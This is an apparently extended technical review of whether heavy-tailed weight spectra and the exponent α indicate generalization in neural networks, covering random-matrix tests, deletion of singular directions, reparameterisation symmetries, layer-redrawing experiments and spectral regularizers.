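Heavy tails do accompany good generalization here, because the tail becomes visible only when there are enough data to recover the weak patterns as well as the strong ones. With 100 inputs and γ = 1, n has to be well above a million, although S has only 5,050 independent entries. With fewer data (but more than d²), the best weight decay gives outliers and zeros instead of a heavy tail. A bulk with outliers can appear whether the student's error is falling or rising.

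The exponent is even less informative about quality. In the heavy-tailed phase it is

α = 1 + 1/γ

which depends only on the teacher. Students that have learned their tasks equally well have an α of 2.67 if γ is 0.6, 2 if γ is 1, and 1.5 if γ is 2. Martin's criterion would class the last of these as overfitted. Stronger weight decay can also leave the exponent unchanged while making the error larger, so even on one task two students with the same α can differ in quality.

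Some of this theory is still conjecture. Its equations rest on established results when n grows in proportion to d² and weight decay stays constant. Defilippis and colleagues assume that the equations also hold for other amounts of data and weight decay, and simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agree closely with them. The analysis covers only the best possible solution to the training problem, so it leaves out the effects of learning rate, batch size and gradient noise. It also assumes that the teacher contains a power law, and does not show that real tasks contain one.

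The link between the spectrum and the function is also specific to this model. In an ordinary deep network, the output does not depend on each layer only through WᵀW, so a layer's spectrum does not describe the function in the same way. Kothapalli and colleagues obtained a broad tail from a teacher with a single direction, so a broad tail does not require a power law in the target. Loftus points out that the effect of label noise on α remains an open question for large language models and vision transformers.

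## Do the largest singular directions carry what was learned?

The singular vectors of a weight matrix, the perpendicular directions it stretches by different factors, show which input patterns a layer responds to. The tail exponent doesn't capture this because it depends only on the eigenvalues. Researchers test whether the singular vectors look random, and delete some of them to see whether the network still works.

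### Three tests for randomness

Thamm and colleagues used three tests that physicists developed for random matrices. The spacing test examines the gaps between neighbouring singular values. These values lie closer together in some parts of a spectrum than in others, so the researchers first rescaled the spectrum to make the average gap 1 everywhere. For a random matrix, the density of gaps of size s is then very close to

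P(s) = (πs/2) · e^(−πs²/4)

This formula is the Wigner surmise, which Eugene Wigner presented at a nuclear physics conference in 1956, according to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026). Small gaps are rare because the values repel one another. Only 0.8% of gaps are below 0.1, compared with 9.5% for independent values.

Number variance extends the test to longer stretches of the spectrum. It measures how much the count of singular values varies between windows of the same length. In windows that contain ten values on average, the variance is about 0.9 for a random matrix and 10 for independent values.

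Training left the spacing and number variance of the singular values almost unchanged. Thamm and colleagues tested the spacings in 22 trained layers, including the large fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19, and could not reject the Wigner surmise, the random-matrix prediction for spacings, in any of them. The number variance also stayed close to the prediction for random matrices.

The third test compares the entries of each singular vector with those expected from a random matrix. In a random matrix with m columns, the m entries of each vector follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, called the Porter–Thomas distribution in this context. For a layer with 512 columns, the standard deviation is about 0.044. A vector that responds strongly to a few inputs has some much larger entries and fails the test. In most of the layers examined, only vectors with large singular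 values departed from the bell curve. One convolutional layer also had unusual vectors with small singular values, but it had too few singular values for a reliable test.

In a larger network, the same group (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*) found that 14.3% of the singular vectors in the first hidden layer departed from the bell curve. These vectors had singular values above 2.3, close to the upper end of the Marchenko–Pastur fit at about 2. Two quite different methods thus put the boundary between noise and structure in nearly the same place.

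The vector test is more informative than the other two, because singular values can have random-looking gaps even when they encode something learned. In the small machines that Aarts and colleagues trained, the data determined where the eigenvalues lay, yet the gaps between learned pairs followed the Wigner surmise. So random-looking gaps do not show that a layer has kept its initial noise.

### Learned weights can look random

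Even the vector test can miss everything a network has learned. Thamm and colleagues describe a student network that perfectly imitates a teacher with random weights. The student's weights would look random in all three tests, although they contain everything needed to reproduce the teacher's answers. The tests can find learned structure only if the task leaves a pattern in the weights that differs from noise. Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification leaves such a pattern, because networks can store the classification rule in a few directions.

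Lazy training, in which a network fits its examples while its weights barely move from their starting values, also hides learning. In rich training, or feature learning, the weights change substantially. Thamm and colleagues controlled how far the weights moved by multiplying the numbers from which the network computes its class probabilities. With a factor of 5, tiny changes in the weights could change the answers, while with a factor of 0.5 the weights had to move further. The table describes the second hidden layer of their small network.

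| Training | Accuracy on new pictures | Spectrum | Vectors that look non-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (factor 5) | 50.4% | Almost unchanged | None |
| Typical (factor 1) | 55.2% | A bulk and some large values | Those with the largest singular values |
| Rich (factor 0.5) | 52.7% | A bulk and more large values | Those with the largest and the smallest |

The lazy network was only about five percentage points less accurate than the best one, yet this layer looked untrained. When Thamm and colleagues reset the layer to its starting weights, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful that the tests did not detect.

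This can happen because noise hides any pattern weaker than the threshold in Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem. For a 512 by 512 matrix, the threshold is half the largest singular value of the noise. A single learned pattern just below it would be undetectable in the trained matrix, and its overall size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) would be about 4% of the noise's.

Subtracting the starting weights makes such changes visible. When Thamm and colleagues did this for the lazy network, the singular vectors with the largest singular values clearly deviated from the bell curve. The gaps between the singular values of the difference still followed the Wigner surmise, even though the difference contains everything that training added. This method requires the starting weights, which are often unavailable for published models.

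### Deleting directions from image classifiers

A removal experiment directly tests whether a network's accuracy depends on particular singular directions. The researcher sets some of a layer's singular values to zero, rebuilds the matrix with the same singular vectors, and measures accuracy without further training. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025), a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy kept that accuracy with only the 60 largest of the 784 singular values in its first layer.

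Staats and colleagues removed singular values, starting with the smallest, from networks trained on CIFAR10. In the second convolutional layer of a small AlexNet, they could remove about 90% before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. When the network had been trained on random labels instead, accuracy fell sharply after they removed about 30%. Memorizing random labels thus used much more of the spectrum than learning the real ones.

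The memorized labels were stored mainly in directions with intermediate singular values, whose vectors still passed the test for randomness. This is a practical counterpart to the random teacher, because random labels have no pattern and the directions that store them need not have one either. A vector that looks like noise may therefore be necessary for the network's answers.

If the rule and the wrong labels occupy different parts of the spectrum, deleting the part that holds the wrong labels should improve accuracy on new pictures. In a fully connected network trained with 40% random labels, removing about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. Staats and colleagues gained up to 6 points when they also shrank the remaining large values to correct for noise, which inflates the singular value of any signal that stands above it.

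The rule and the noise do not always separate. Filtering did not help networks trained far beyond the point of fitting every example. The researchers attribute this to the rule and the noise mixing in the same directions. Filtering also did not improve the test accuracy of VGG19 trained on ordinary labels.

A control experiment makes the effect of removing singular values harder to interpret. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR10, but kept the first two layers of one frozen at their random starting weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values from those two layers in each network until 80% of their total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one did no better than guessing.

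The frozen random layers had learned nothing, but the network could not work without most of their directions because later layers had learned to use the signals they produced. Removing directions therefore shows what a network depends on, which may differ from where it stores what it has learned. The control also suggests that the largest directions are enough in many trained layers because feature learning concentrates the useful signals there, whereas a random layer spreads them over many directions.

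### Why a large singular value can be unimportant

A singular value measures how strongly a layer would amplify an input in a given direction, but not how often such inputs occur. For example, a layer might multiply inputs by 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, while its actual inputs are much stronger along the second.

| Singular value | Typical input along the direction | Typical output | Share of the squared output |
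|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 99.6% |

Deleting the direction with the large singular value would barely change the layer's output, while deleting the other would remove nearly all of it. In general, if sᵢ is a singular value and cᵢ is the average squared input along its direction, the average squared output is

s₁²c₁ + s₂²c₂ + …

The weights determine the s values, but estimating the c values requires data. A metric computed from weights alone therefore cannot distinguish this layer from one whose inputs lie mostly along the first direction.

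Real inputs often line up with particular singular directions. Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors of three language models with the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best match in one BERT matrix exceeded 0.5 for vectors at both ends of the spectrum. Chance would typically give about 0.12 in 768 dimensions. This shows that the small end of the spectrum also contains learned structure. But the measure takes the best match with any input direction, however little the inputs vary along it, so a high value does not show that the layer receives strong signals in that direction.

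The importance of a direction also depends on what the network does with the output. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the last matrix of a language model, which scores every possible next word (or piece of a word). A small change in these scores can affect the choice between two words more than a large one. Xu uses the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. If their scores were 5.0 and 4.9, raising both by 3 would leave "cup" ahead, but raising only "glass" by 0.2 would reverse the order.

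Xu found that in ten language models, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values carry a large share of such differences between leading candidates. Changes along these directions moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. Most of the harm to prediction came from a minority of texts.

Xu also deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions. In every model, deleting the directions with the smallest singular values harmed prediction more than deleting the same number at random. Choosing directions by both their singular values and how much the inputs varied along them mostly avoided this harm, as the formula for the average squared output suggests.

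### Deleting directions from language models

In the best-known removal experiment on language models, deleting small singular values improved the answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER, which searches for a single weight matrix whose smaller singular values can be removed. They used one part of each dataset to choose the matrix and how much to remove, and measured accuracy on the rest.

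| Test | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts from Wikipedia) | 17.3% → 19.3% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| WikidataQA | 28.0% → 30.7% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.2% → 56.2% | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
| HotPotQA (long answers) | 6.1% → 6.7% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |

In some cases they removed about 99% of a matrix's directions. The benefit came mostly from reducing the later layers' feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately, and the same treatment did harm in early layers. GPT-J also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 4.8 to at most 5.0, depending on the matrix.

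When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of a GPT-J matrix, the model answered with common words such as "the", or with a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. So the small components were not simply noise. The facts that became accessible after deleting them were mostly rare in the training text. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these components hold competing answers that outweigh a weakly learned fact.

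Staats and colleagues tested this more systematically on Pythia, a language model with 410 million weights. They divided the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Deleting the largest tenth always did the most harm. In the feed-forward matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting groups from the middle, so the importance of a direction there does not consistently decrease with its singular value.

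Staats and colleagues also tried to explain why LASER's deletions help while other studies find small singular values essential. They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on a set of yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards caused a sharp fall. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small directions. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from an earlier deletion. The result shows that the fine-tuned model needs these directions, but they may have mattered before fine-tuning as well.

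*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) appears to give the clearest evidence that the largest directions carry what was learned. The researchers deleted singular values from language models' attention matrices, which control how words influence one another. They removed either the values above their estimate of the Marchenko–Pastur edge or an equal number from below it. Guessing would score about 25%, 25% and 50% on the three tests.

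| Model and deleted values | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all above the edge | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, equal number below the edge | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, equal number below the edge, value matrices only | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |

The first two rows differ sharply, but they come from different models. Also, about 37% of the singular values in Mistral's query matrices lie above the edge, which is far more than a small set of spikes. They account for 87% of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is unsurprising that the model stops working without them.

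The edge seems to be much too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by one plus the ratio of the matrix's long side to its short side. For a square matrix of pure noise with variance 1, the standard formula would then put the edge at about 1.3 instead of 4, and roughly 31% of the singular values would count as outliers. The experiment therefore shows that the upper third of the spectrum is necessary, but not that the Marchenko–Pastur law separates learned directions from random ones.

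The last row suggests the opposite. Dewage and colleagues deleted only about a fifth of the singular values in each of LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, which determine what information attention passes between words. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, still fell to the level of guessing. They tried only one random selection, so repeating the experiment with others would show how typical this result is.

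### The directions of a change

The singular directions of a trained matrix can differ greatly from those of the weight change that produced a particular skill. This matters when a language model that has already done most of its learning is trained further on a narrower task. One method for this further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems, and training reinforces the correct ones.

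*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that this kind of training makes little change to the directions with the largest singular values and preserves the spectrum. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, changes those directions and distorts the spectrum. A model can therefore get better at reasoning without a corresponding change in these directions.

The change in the weights can still be concentrated. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compared the weights before and after such training and found that most of the improvement in reasoning came from the largest singular direction of the difference, although that direction did not account for most of the difference's size. Similarly, the lazy image classifier's learned structure stood out in the change but was not visible in the full matrix. Comparing two versions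 of a model is therefore a better way to find a skill acquired late in training than looking for the largest directions in the final version.

### What location leaves unexplained

There is good evidence that the largest singular directions carry most of what image classifiers learn. The vector tests and the removal experiments agree on this, and neither depends on the tail being a power law (the same group rejected that form for most of the layers it tested). In transformers, the largest directions are usually necessary, but the smallest can matter too. These findings about which directions carry learned information are better supported than the claim that a smaller α indicates a better network, and they do not imply that claim.

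Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) separated the two claims in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*. They kept every singular direction of the feed-forward matrices but moved the singular values closer to their geometric mean or further from it. Their setting of −0.15 shrinks a singular value from ten times the mean to about seven times, and would raise the α of a power-law tail from 3 to about 3.35. At this setting, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.1% of a set of school arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, up from 32.4%.

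The model scored much higher with the lighter tail, although Luan and colleagues picked the best of nine settings on the same problems they report. On harder mathematics problems, the same model did best with a slightly heavier tail, but gained only 1.6 percentage points. So the best balance between large and small directions depends on the task, even when the directions stay the same.

The location of a direction also doesn't show what the network computes with it. Suppose that deleting one direction makes a model fail at addition. The direction might help the model recognise digits, carry a number to the next column, or keep signals at a size that later layers can use, and deleting it would give the same result in all three cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to vary the inputs, record when the direction becomes active, and follow its effect through the later layers.

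## Can the exponent change while the function stays the same?

Many sets of weights can make a network compute the same function, and so reach the same accuracy. If the tail exponent differs between such sets, the function alone does not determine the exponent.

### Exact symmetries

Many image classifiers use the ReLU, a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive number b,

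ReLU(bz) = b · ReLU(z)

Multiplying all the weights of one layer by b and dividing those of the next layer by b therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the first layer also adds constants to its results, these must be multiplied by b too. With b = 10, the largest eigenvalue of the first layer grows 100-fold and that of the second shrinks 100-fold. α stays the same in both layers because it depends only on ratios of eigenvalues. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that most of the data-free metrics they consider can change arbitrarily while the function stays the same.

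Some metrics, such as the logarithm of the spectral norm, do not change when averaged over layers, because one layer's logarithm rises by exactly as much as the other's falls. Weighted alpha does change, because it multiplies each logarithm by that layer's α. If the two layers have exponents of 4 and 2, setting b to 10 adds 8 to the first layer's contribution and subtracts 4 from the second's, which raises the average by 2.

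A finer version of the symmetry also changes α. Let W₁ have one row for each hidden neuron and W₂ one column for each. D is a diagonal matrix with a positive entry for each neuron, and the change is

W₁ → DW₁ and W₂ → W₂D⁻¹

If a neuron's scaling factor is 2, its value of 3 becomes 6, and the next layer's weights on that neuron are halved to compensate. The network's output stays the same, but the rows of W₁ now have different relative sizes.

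The effect is easiest to calculate when W₁ is orthogonal, meaning that it is square and all its singular values are 1. Then W₁W₁ᵀ is the identity matrix, and

(DW₁)(DW₁)ᵀ = D(W₁W₁ᵀ)D = D²

The singular values of the new layer are therefore the entries of D, which we can choose freely. The formula from *HTMuon* gives an α of 2, 3 and 4 for entries proportional to k^(−1/2), k^(−1/4) and k^(−1/6), respectively, but all three networks compute the same function.

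If W₂ is also orthogonal, its new singular values are the reciprocals of the entries of D. Both layers have the same heavy tail if half the entries of D follow a power law above 1 and the other half are their reciprocals, because D and D⁻¹ then contain the same numbers.

A real trained layer is not orthogonal, so D gives less control over its spectrum. For example, D cannot increase the number of non-zero singular values. Other architectures also allow changes to the weights that have little or no effect on the function. Batch normalization brings each channel's signal to a standard size, so multiplying a channel's incoming weights by a positive number has almost no effect once one updates the stored averages. Transformers often use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, but in each attention head one can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the output matrix by that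 matrix's inverse without changing the function.

Training does not pick freely among these equivalent networks. Suppose a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights each have a total squared size of 1. Scaling the neuron by d changes the sum of the two to

d² + 1/d²

The sum is 2 when d = 1 but about 100 when d = 10. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so it steers training away from unevenly scaled copies. α could therefore still carry information about ordinarily trained networks.

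Wilson and colleagues' free energy also depends on how neurons are scaled. With the best regularizer, multiplying the whole last layer by one factor doesn't change the free energy, but scaling neurons separately generally does. Their derivation partly avoids this problem by assuming that the last layer has the smallest weights that fit the training outputs. Most rescaled copies of a network violate that assumption. A metric defined on one preferred copy for each function can be consistent, as long as real networks are close to that copy.

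### The earlier dispute over flat minima

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the same symmetry to argue against another popular explanation of generalization, that flat minima generalize better. A minimum is a set of weights at which no small change reduces the training error. It is flat if the error stays low over a wide region around it and sharp if the error soon rises.

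Multiplying one layer's weights by b and dividing the next layer's by b leaves the function the same but changes the curvature of the error. The curvature falls by a factor of b² with respect to the first layer's weights and rises by a factor of b² with respect to the second's. With b = 10, the error surface becomes 100 times as sharp in some directions. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with nonzero curvature can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the low-error region around a minimum, but this volume is infinite for every minimum, so this definition makes them all infinitely flat.

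They accepted that, among the minima ordinary training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter, but argued that flatness cannot explain this without considering how the network represents its function. They found no similar problem with sharpness measured in a random subset of directions.

Later work did not settle whether flatness predicts generalization. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that scaling neurons separately can still alter flatness measures. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found two-layer ReLU networks in which flatness provably implies generalization and others in which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, depending on the data and the network's design. The link between α and generalization could depend on these too,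 so we need experiments as well as the symmetry argument.

### Resetting and redrawing layers

In their main experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues replace a layer's weights instead of rescaling them. Resetting returns one layer of a trained network to its own starting weights. Redrawing gives it new random weights from the same distribution. Both tests come from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019), which found that resetting some layers did no harm, while resetting others reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

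The 100 small networks each had five hidden layers of 512 units and recognised MNIST digits with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The table combines their accuracy changes with the original exponents from a workshop version of the work, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2025).

| Layer | α after training | Change in accuracy when reset | Change in accuracy when redrawn |
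|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | −39.9 points | −86.9 points |
| 2 | 4.2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Resetting a middle layer barely changed accuracy, while redrawing any layer reduced it to chance. α did not distinguish the two cases. Its rank correlation with accuracy across reset and redrawn layers ranged from −0.21 to 0.13 and averaged −0.05. Six other metrics, including weighted alpha, the spectral norm and the stable rank, did no better.

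These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiment's design almost guarantees them. A layer's starting weights and its redrawn weights are random draws from the same distribution. They differ only in that the rest of the network trained alongside the starting weights and not the redrawn ones. No measure computed from one layer's weights alone could reliably distinguish the two sets, however well it described trained layers.

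A further test supports this explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues redrew the sizes of the weights but kept the signs of the starting weights, and the network did better than with fully redrawn weights. They also measured how often a unit was active in only one of the two versions of the layer, the altered or the original. The frequency of these mismatches had an average rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. It predicts accuracy much better than α does, but computing it requires data and the original network.

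The original exponents are more informative than the correlations. Prakash and Martin describe α as a measure of each layer's contribution to generalization, with smaller values being better. Yet the first layer had the largest exponent, and the network depended most on that layer's learned weights. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* would class it as undertrained because its α is above 4. The layer's shape, 784 by 512, affects α and might explain the high value. But shape cannot explain why four layers of identical shape, with a supposedly healthy α, could lose almost everything they had learned while performance fell by only one to six percentage points.

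### The same test on published networks

Redrawing does less damage in many larger networks. These usually have residual connections, which add a layer's output to a signal that bypasses the layer. If the layer's contribution is small, replacing it with noise may hardly matter.

The starting weights of ResNet34, ViT, GPT2 and GPT2-Large were not available, so Mason-Williams and colleagues redrew each layer ten times. They redrew and reset each layer of Pythia-1B once. Accuracy in the table is the share of ImageNet pictures classified correctly for the two image classifiers, and the share of next words (or pieces of words) predicted correctly in Wikipedia text for the language models.

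| Network and type of layer redrawn | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Average α of the redrawn layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, second convolution in a block | 73.3% | 36.4% | 23.9 |
| ResNet34, downsampling | 73.3% | 15.8% | 6.8 |
| ViT, attention inputs | 79.1% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| ViT, first feed-forward | 79.1% | 52.8% | 16.7 |
| GPT2, attention inputs | 39.1% | 36.5% | 16.6 |
| GPT2-Large, attention inputs | 43.9% | 43.6% | 22.9 |
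| Pythia-1B, attention inputs | 47.7% | 41.6% | 33.6 |
| Pythia-1B, first feed-forward | 47.7% | 32.2% | 29.3 |

Before the change, each of the five networks had an average α between 3.4 and 4.8. The α of a single GPT2-Large layer could move far outside the range of 2 to 6 while the model lost only 0.3 percentage points. Resetting Pythia-1B's layers gave results similar to redrawing.

The average rank correlation between α and accuracy was 0.01 for ResNet34, −0.04 for both ViT and GPT2, and −0.13 for GPT2-Large. For Pythia-1B, the correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.39 depending on the type of layer and kind of change, but each was based on only 16 layers. The near-zero averages are again unsurprising, because ten redraws of the same layer differ only by chance.

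### How much of the theory do these results refute?

Martin and Mahoney do not appear to have published a response to the November 2026 paper. Their earlier statements nevertheless suggest several defences.

Replacing a layer preserves the function only approximately, although Mason-Williams and colleagues call these changes "functionally preserving reparametrisations". After they reset the fourth layer of a digit recogniser, it gave the same answer as before on 96.8% of the test images, but its average loss rose by 0.32. This means the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct digit fell by about 27%. Redrawing the first feed-forward layer in one of Pythia-1B's blocks preserved the function poorly and worsened the result by about 15 points on average. The changes to attention layers in ViT and GPT2-Large preserve the function much more closely, and the neuron-by-neuron symmetry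 preserves it exactly.

A second defence is that α correctly described the altered layers. A layer of fresh random numbers has learned nothing, and an α of 18 or 23 is a sign that its weights are random-like. The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization does not include the claim that a network needs every layer. On this view, GPT2-Large did well because its other layers compensated.

This reply is reasonable, but it limits what α can show. If a network can do almost as well with a random layer, we can infer little about the quality of the whole network from a large α in one layer. A small α doesn't show that a layer matters, either. The theory would need another way to find out which layers the network depends on, and the experiments suggest that this takes data.

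Altering a network after training is also different from comparing networks as training left them. α could reflect how well training went even if changing it by hand has no effect on accuracy, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature even though holding a match to it changes the reading without warming the room. These experiments don't change the finding that more accurate models among the contest networks tended to have a smaller α. The paper's claim that such metrics are unrelated to performance or training therefore goes too far.

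The strongest remaining difficulty is with using α to judge a network. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether an altered layer's α fell between 2 and 6 and whether the network's accuracy stayed within 10% of the original. They found these shares.

| Network | Accuracy preserved when α was between 2 and 6 | Accuracy preserved when α was outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | 44% | 39% |
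| ResNet34 | 0% (0 of 25) | 2% |
| ViT | 100% (12 of 12) | 84% |
| GPT2 | 71% (5 of 7) | 90% |
| GPT2-Large | 88% (7 of 8) | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | No cases | 80% |

Mason-Williams and colleagues label these columns as true and false positive rates, but they seem to have swapped the prediction and the outcome. In GPT2, for example, the percentages for each type of layer imply that seven redrawn layers had an α in the range, and five of those seven would give the 71.4% they report. Under this reading, the numbers still show no consistent advantage for the supposedly healthy range, though few of the large networks' redrawn layers fell within it.

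ResNet34 is the clearest case of damage that α does not detect. In 25 of its 370 redraws, the new layer had an α between 2 and 6, and all 25 networks failed the accuracy test. Thirteen of those redraws were of downsampling layers, which change the size of the signal between stages.

Averaging α across layers can hide a severe fault. Redrawing ResNet34's output layer reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The other 36 layers kept their exponents, so the network's average α could hardly change. Martin and Mahoney's 2021 procedure leaves out layers with an α of 8 or more, and the redrawn output layers averaged 11.8, so it would often leave out the layer that caused the failure. Someone who inspected each layer separately would see a warning in the output layer, but they would see a similar warning in GPT2-Large's redrawn attention layers, where almost nothing was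 wrong.

### Choosing the exponent before training

Altering trained networks cannot show whether a network needs a particular exponent to learn, so Mason-Williams and colleagues also controlled the spectra of their small digit-recognition networks from the start of training.

One experiment began with ten ordinary sets of starting weights and adjusted their singular values in 40 steps, either making them more equal, which raises α, or making a single value dominate. Before training, α was unrelated to accuracy, as expected for networks that had not learned anything. After training, the results depended on the starting weights.

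| Average α at the start | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 3 | Failed to generalize, and α stayed about the same |
| Elsewhere in the range up to 6 | Generalized, and α stayed in the range |
| Above 6 | Generalized, and α fell towards the range |

The final α generally rose with the starting α. The relation was erratic for networks with nearly equal starting singular values, but became much clearer when the researchers required each fitted tail to contain at least 50 eigenvalues (except in the last layer, which has only ten). They conclude that ordinary initialization partly explains why trained networks tend to have an α between 2 and 6. This is a good reason not to treat a typical α as ideal.

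The failures at low α are harder to interpret. Those networks started with one direction dominating every layer, so most of the information in a picture may have been lost before it reached the output. An exponent between 2 and 3 therefore does not guarantee success, but these networks probably failed because they lacked usable directions, not because of α itself. Martin and Mahoney would predict the fall in α among networks that started above 6, and Mason-Williams and colleagues accept that it gives some support to the idea that training makes spectra heavier-tailed.

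Another experiment held the singular values fixed throughout training, so that only the singular vectors could change. Ten networks had α between 2 and 6, ten between 10 and 12, and ten between 18 and 20. The last group reached 90.2% accuracy on MNIST, and the three groups did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. If a small α were necessary for generalization, the first group should have done clearly better.

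Two details weaken this result. First, the first group's exponents were near the top of their range, averaging 5.1, 5.0 and 5.4 in the third, fourth and sixth layers. The experiment therefore compared α of about 5 with much larger values, and did not test the supposed ideal of 2. Second, all three groups fell well short of the 96.8% that ordinary training achieved. A classifier with no hidden layers reaches about 92% on MNIST, so networks at 90% are making poor use of their depth. Mason-Williams and colleagues blame the fixed singular values for restricting the networks too strongly. This restriction could also hide any benefit of a better exponent.

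Their last experiment avoids much of this problem. They wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U's columns are the output directions, V's columns are the input directions, and Σ holds the singular values. All singular values started at 1, and training could change only some of the three parts.

| What training could change | Accuracy on MNIST | Average α at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
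| Output directions only | 93.2% | About 100,000 |
| Input directions only | 94.9% | About 100,000 |
| Both sets of directions | 95.5% | About 100,000 |
| Output directions and singular values | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| Input directions and singular values | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| Everything | 97.5% | 34.5 |

The program returns an α of 100,000 when all the singular values are almost equal. These networks had no tail, yet they classified up to 95.5% of new digits correctly. The networks that could change only their singular values had the smallest α in the table and by far the lowest accuracy. Learning this task depends much more on the directions than on the spectrum.

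The singular values still mattered, although Mason-Williams and colleagues call their contribution marginal. Letting the singular values change along with both sets of directions cut the error from 4.5% to 2.5%. This gain may not have come from a heavier tail. A layer whose singular values are all 1 cannot amplify its input, so letting them change also allows the network to produce larger outputs and more confident predictions.

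The fully trainable networks are the most direct counterexample to the idea that α must fall within a certain range. Training could change every part of their weight matrices, and they were slightly more accurate than the 100 ordinary networks, but their average α was 34.5, compared with about 4 for the ordinary networks' layers. A few layers with nearly flat spectra could account for much of that average, and harder tasks might constrain the spectrum more. During training, α fell steadily from 249 after the first pass through the data, in the direction the theory predicts, but it never came close to 6, and the networks still generalized well.

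## Does acting on the exponent improve networks?

If α measures how well a layer has learned, using it to decide how to train or compress that layer should produce a better network. Several methods do this, and most beat the ordinary procedure, but that alone doesn't show that α is the reason. A method may help because it treats layers unequally, because it adds a setting to tune, or because α correlates with something simpler, such as a norm or the layer's depth. Ablations, in which researchers rerun a method with one part removed or replaced (for example, with another metric in place of α), can help distinguish these explanations.

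### Rewarding heavy tails directly

The earliest of these methods encouraged heavy tails by adding a penalty to the training error. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried four versions of the penalty in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*. One penalized weighted alpha and another penalized the stable rank. A third assumed that the eigenvalues follow a power law, and the fourth assumed that the largest eigenvalue follows a Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many heavy-tailed numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new images. KMNIST is a collection of handwritten Japanese characters.

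| Penalty | Fully connected network, KMNIST | Fully connected network, CIFAR10 | ResNet18, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19 | 54.97 | 92.65 |
| Ordinary weight decay | 89.44 | 55.56 | 93.15 |
| Weighted alpha | 89.60 | 55.72 | 93.04 |
| Stable rank | 89.48 | 55.82 | 93.19 |
| Power-law assumption | 89.58 | 55.44 | 92.85 |
| Fréchet assumption | 89.64 | 55.45 | 93.07 |

No penalty beat ordinary weight decay by more than 0.26 percentage points, and on ResNet18 the weighted-alpha penalty did slightly worse than weight decay. The stable-rank penalty, which needs no power-law fit, did best in both CIFAR10 columns.

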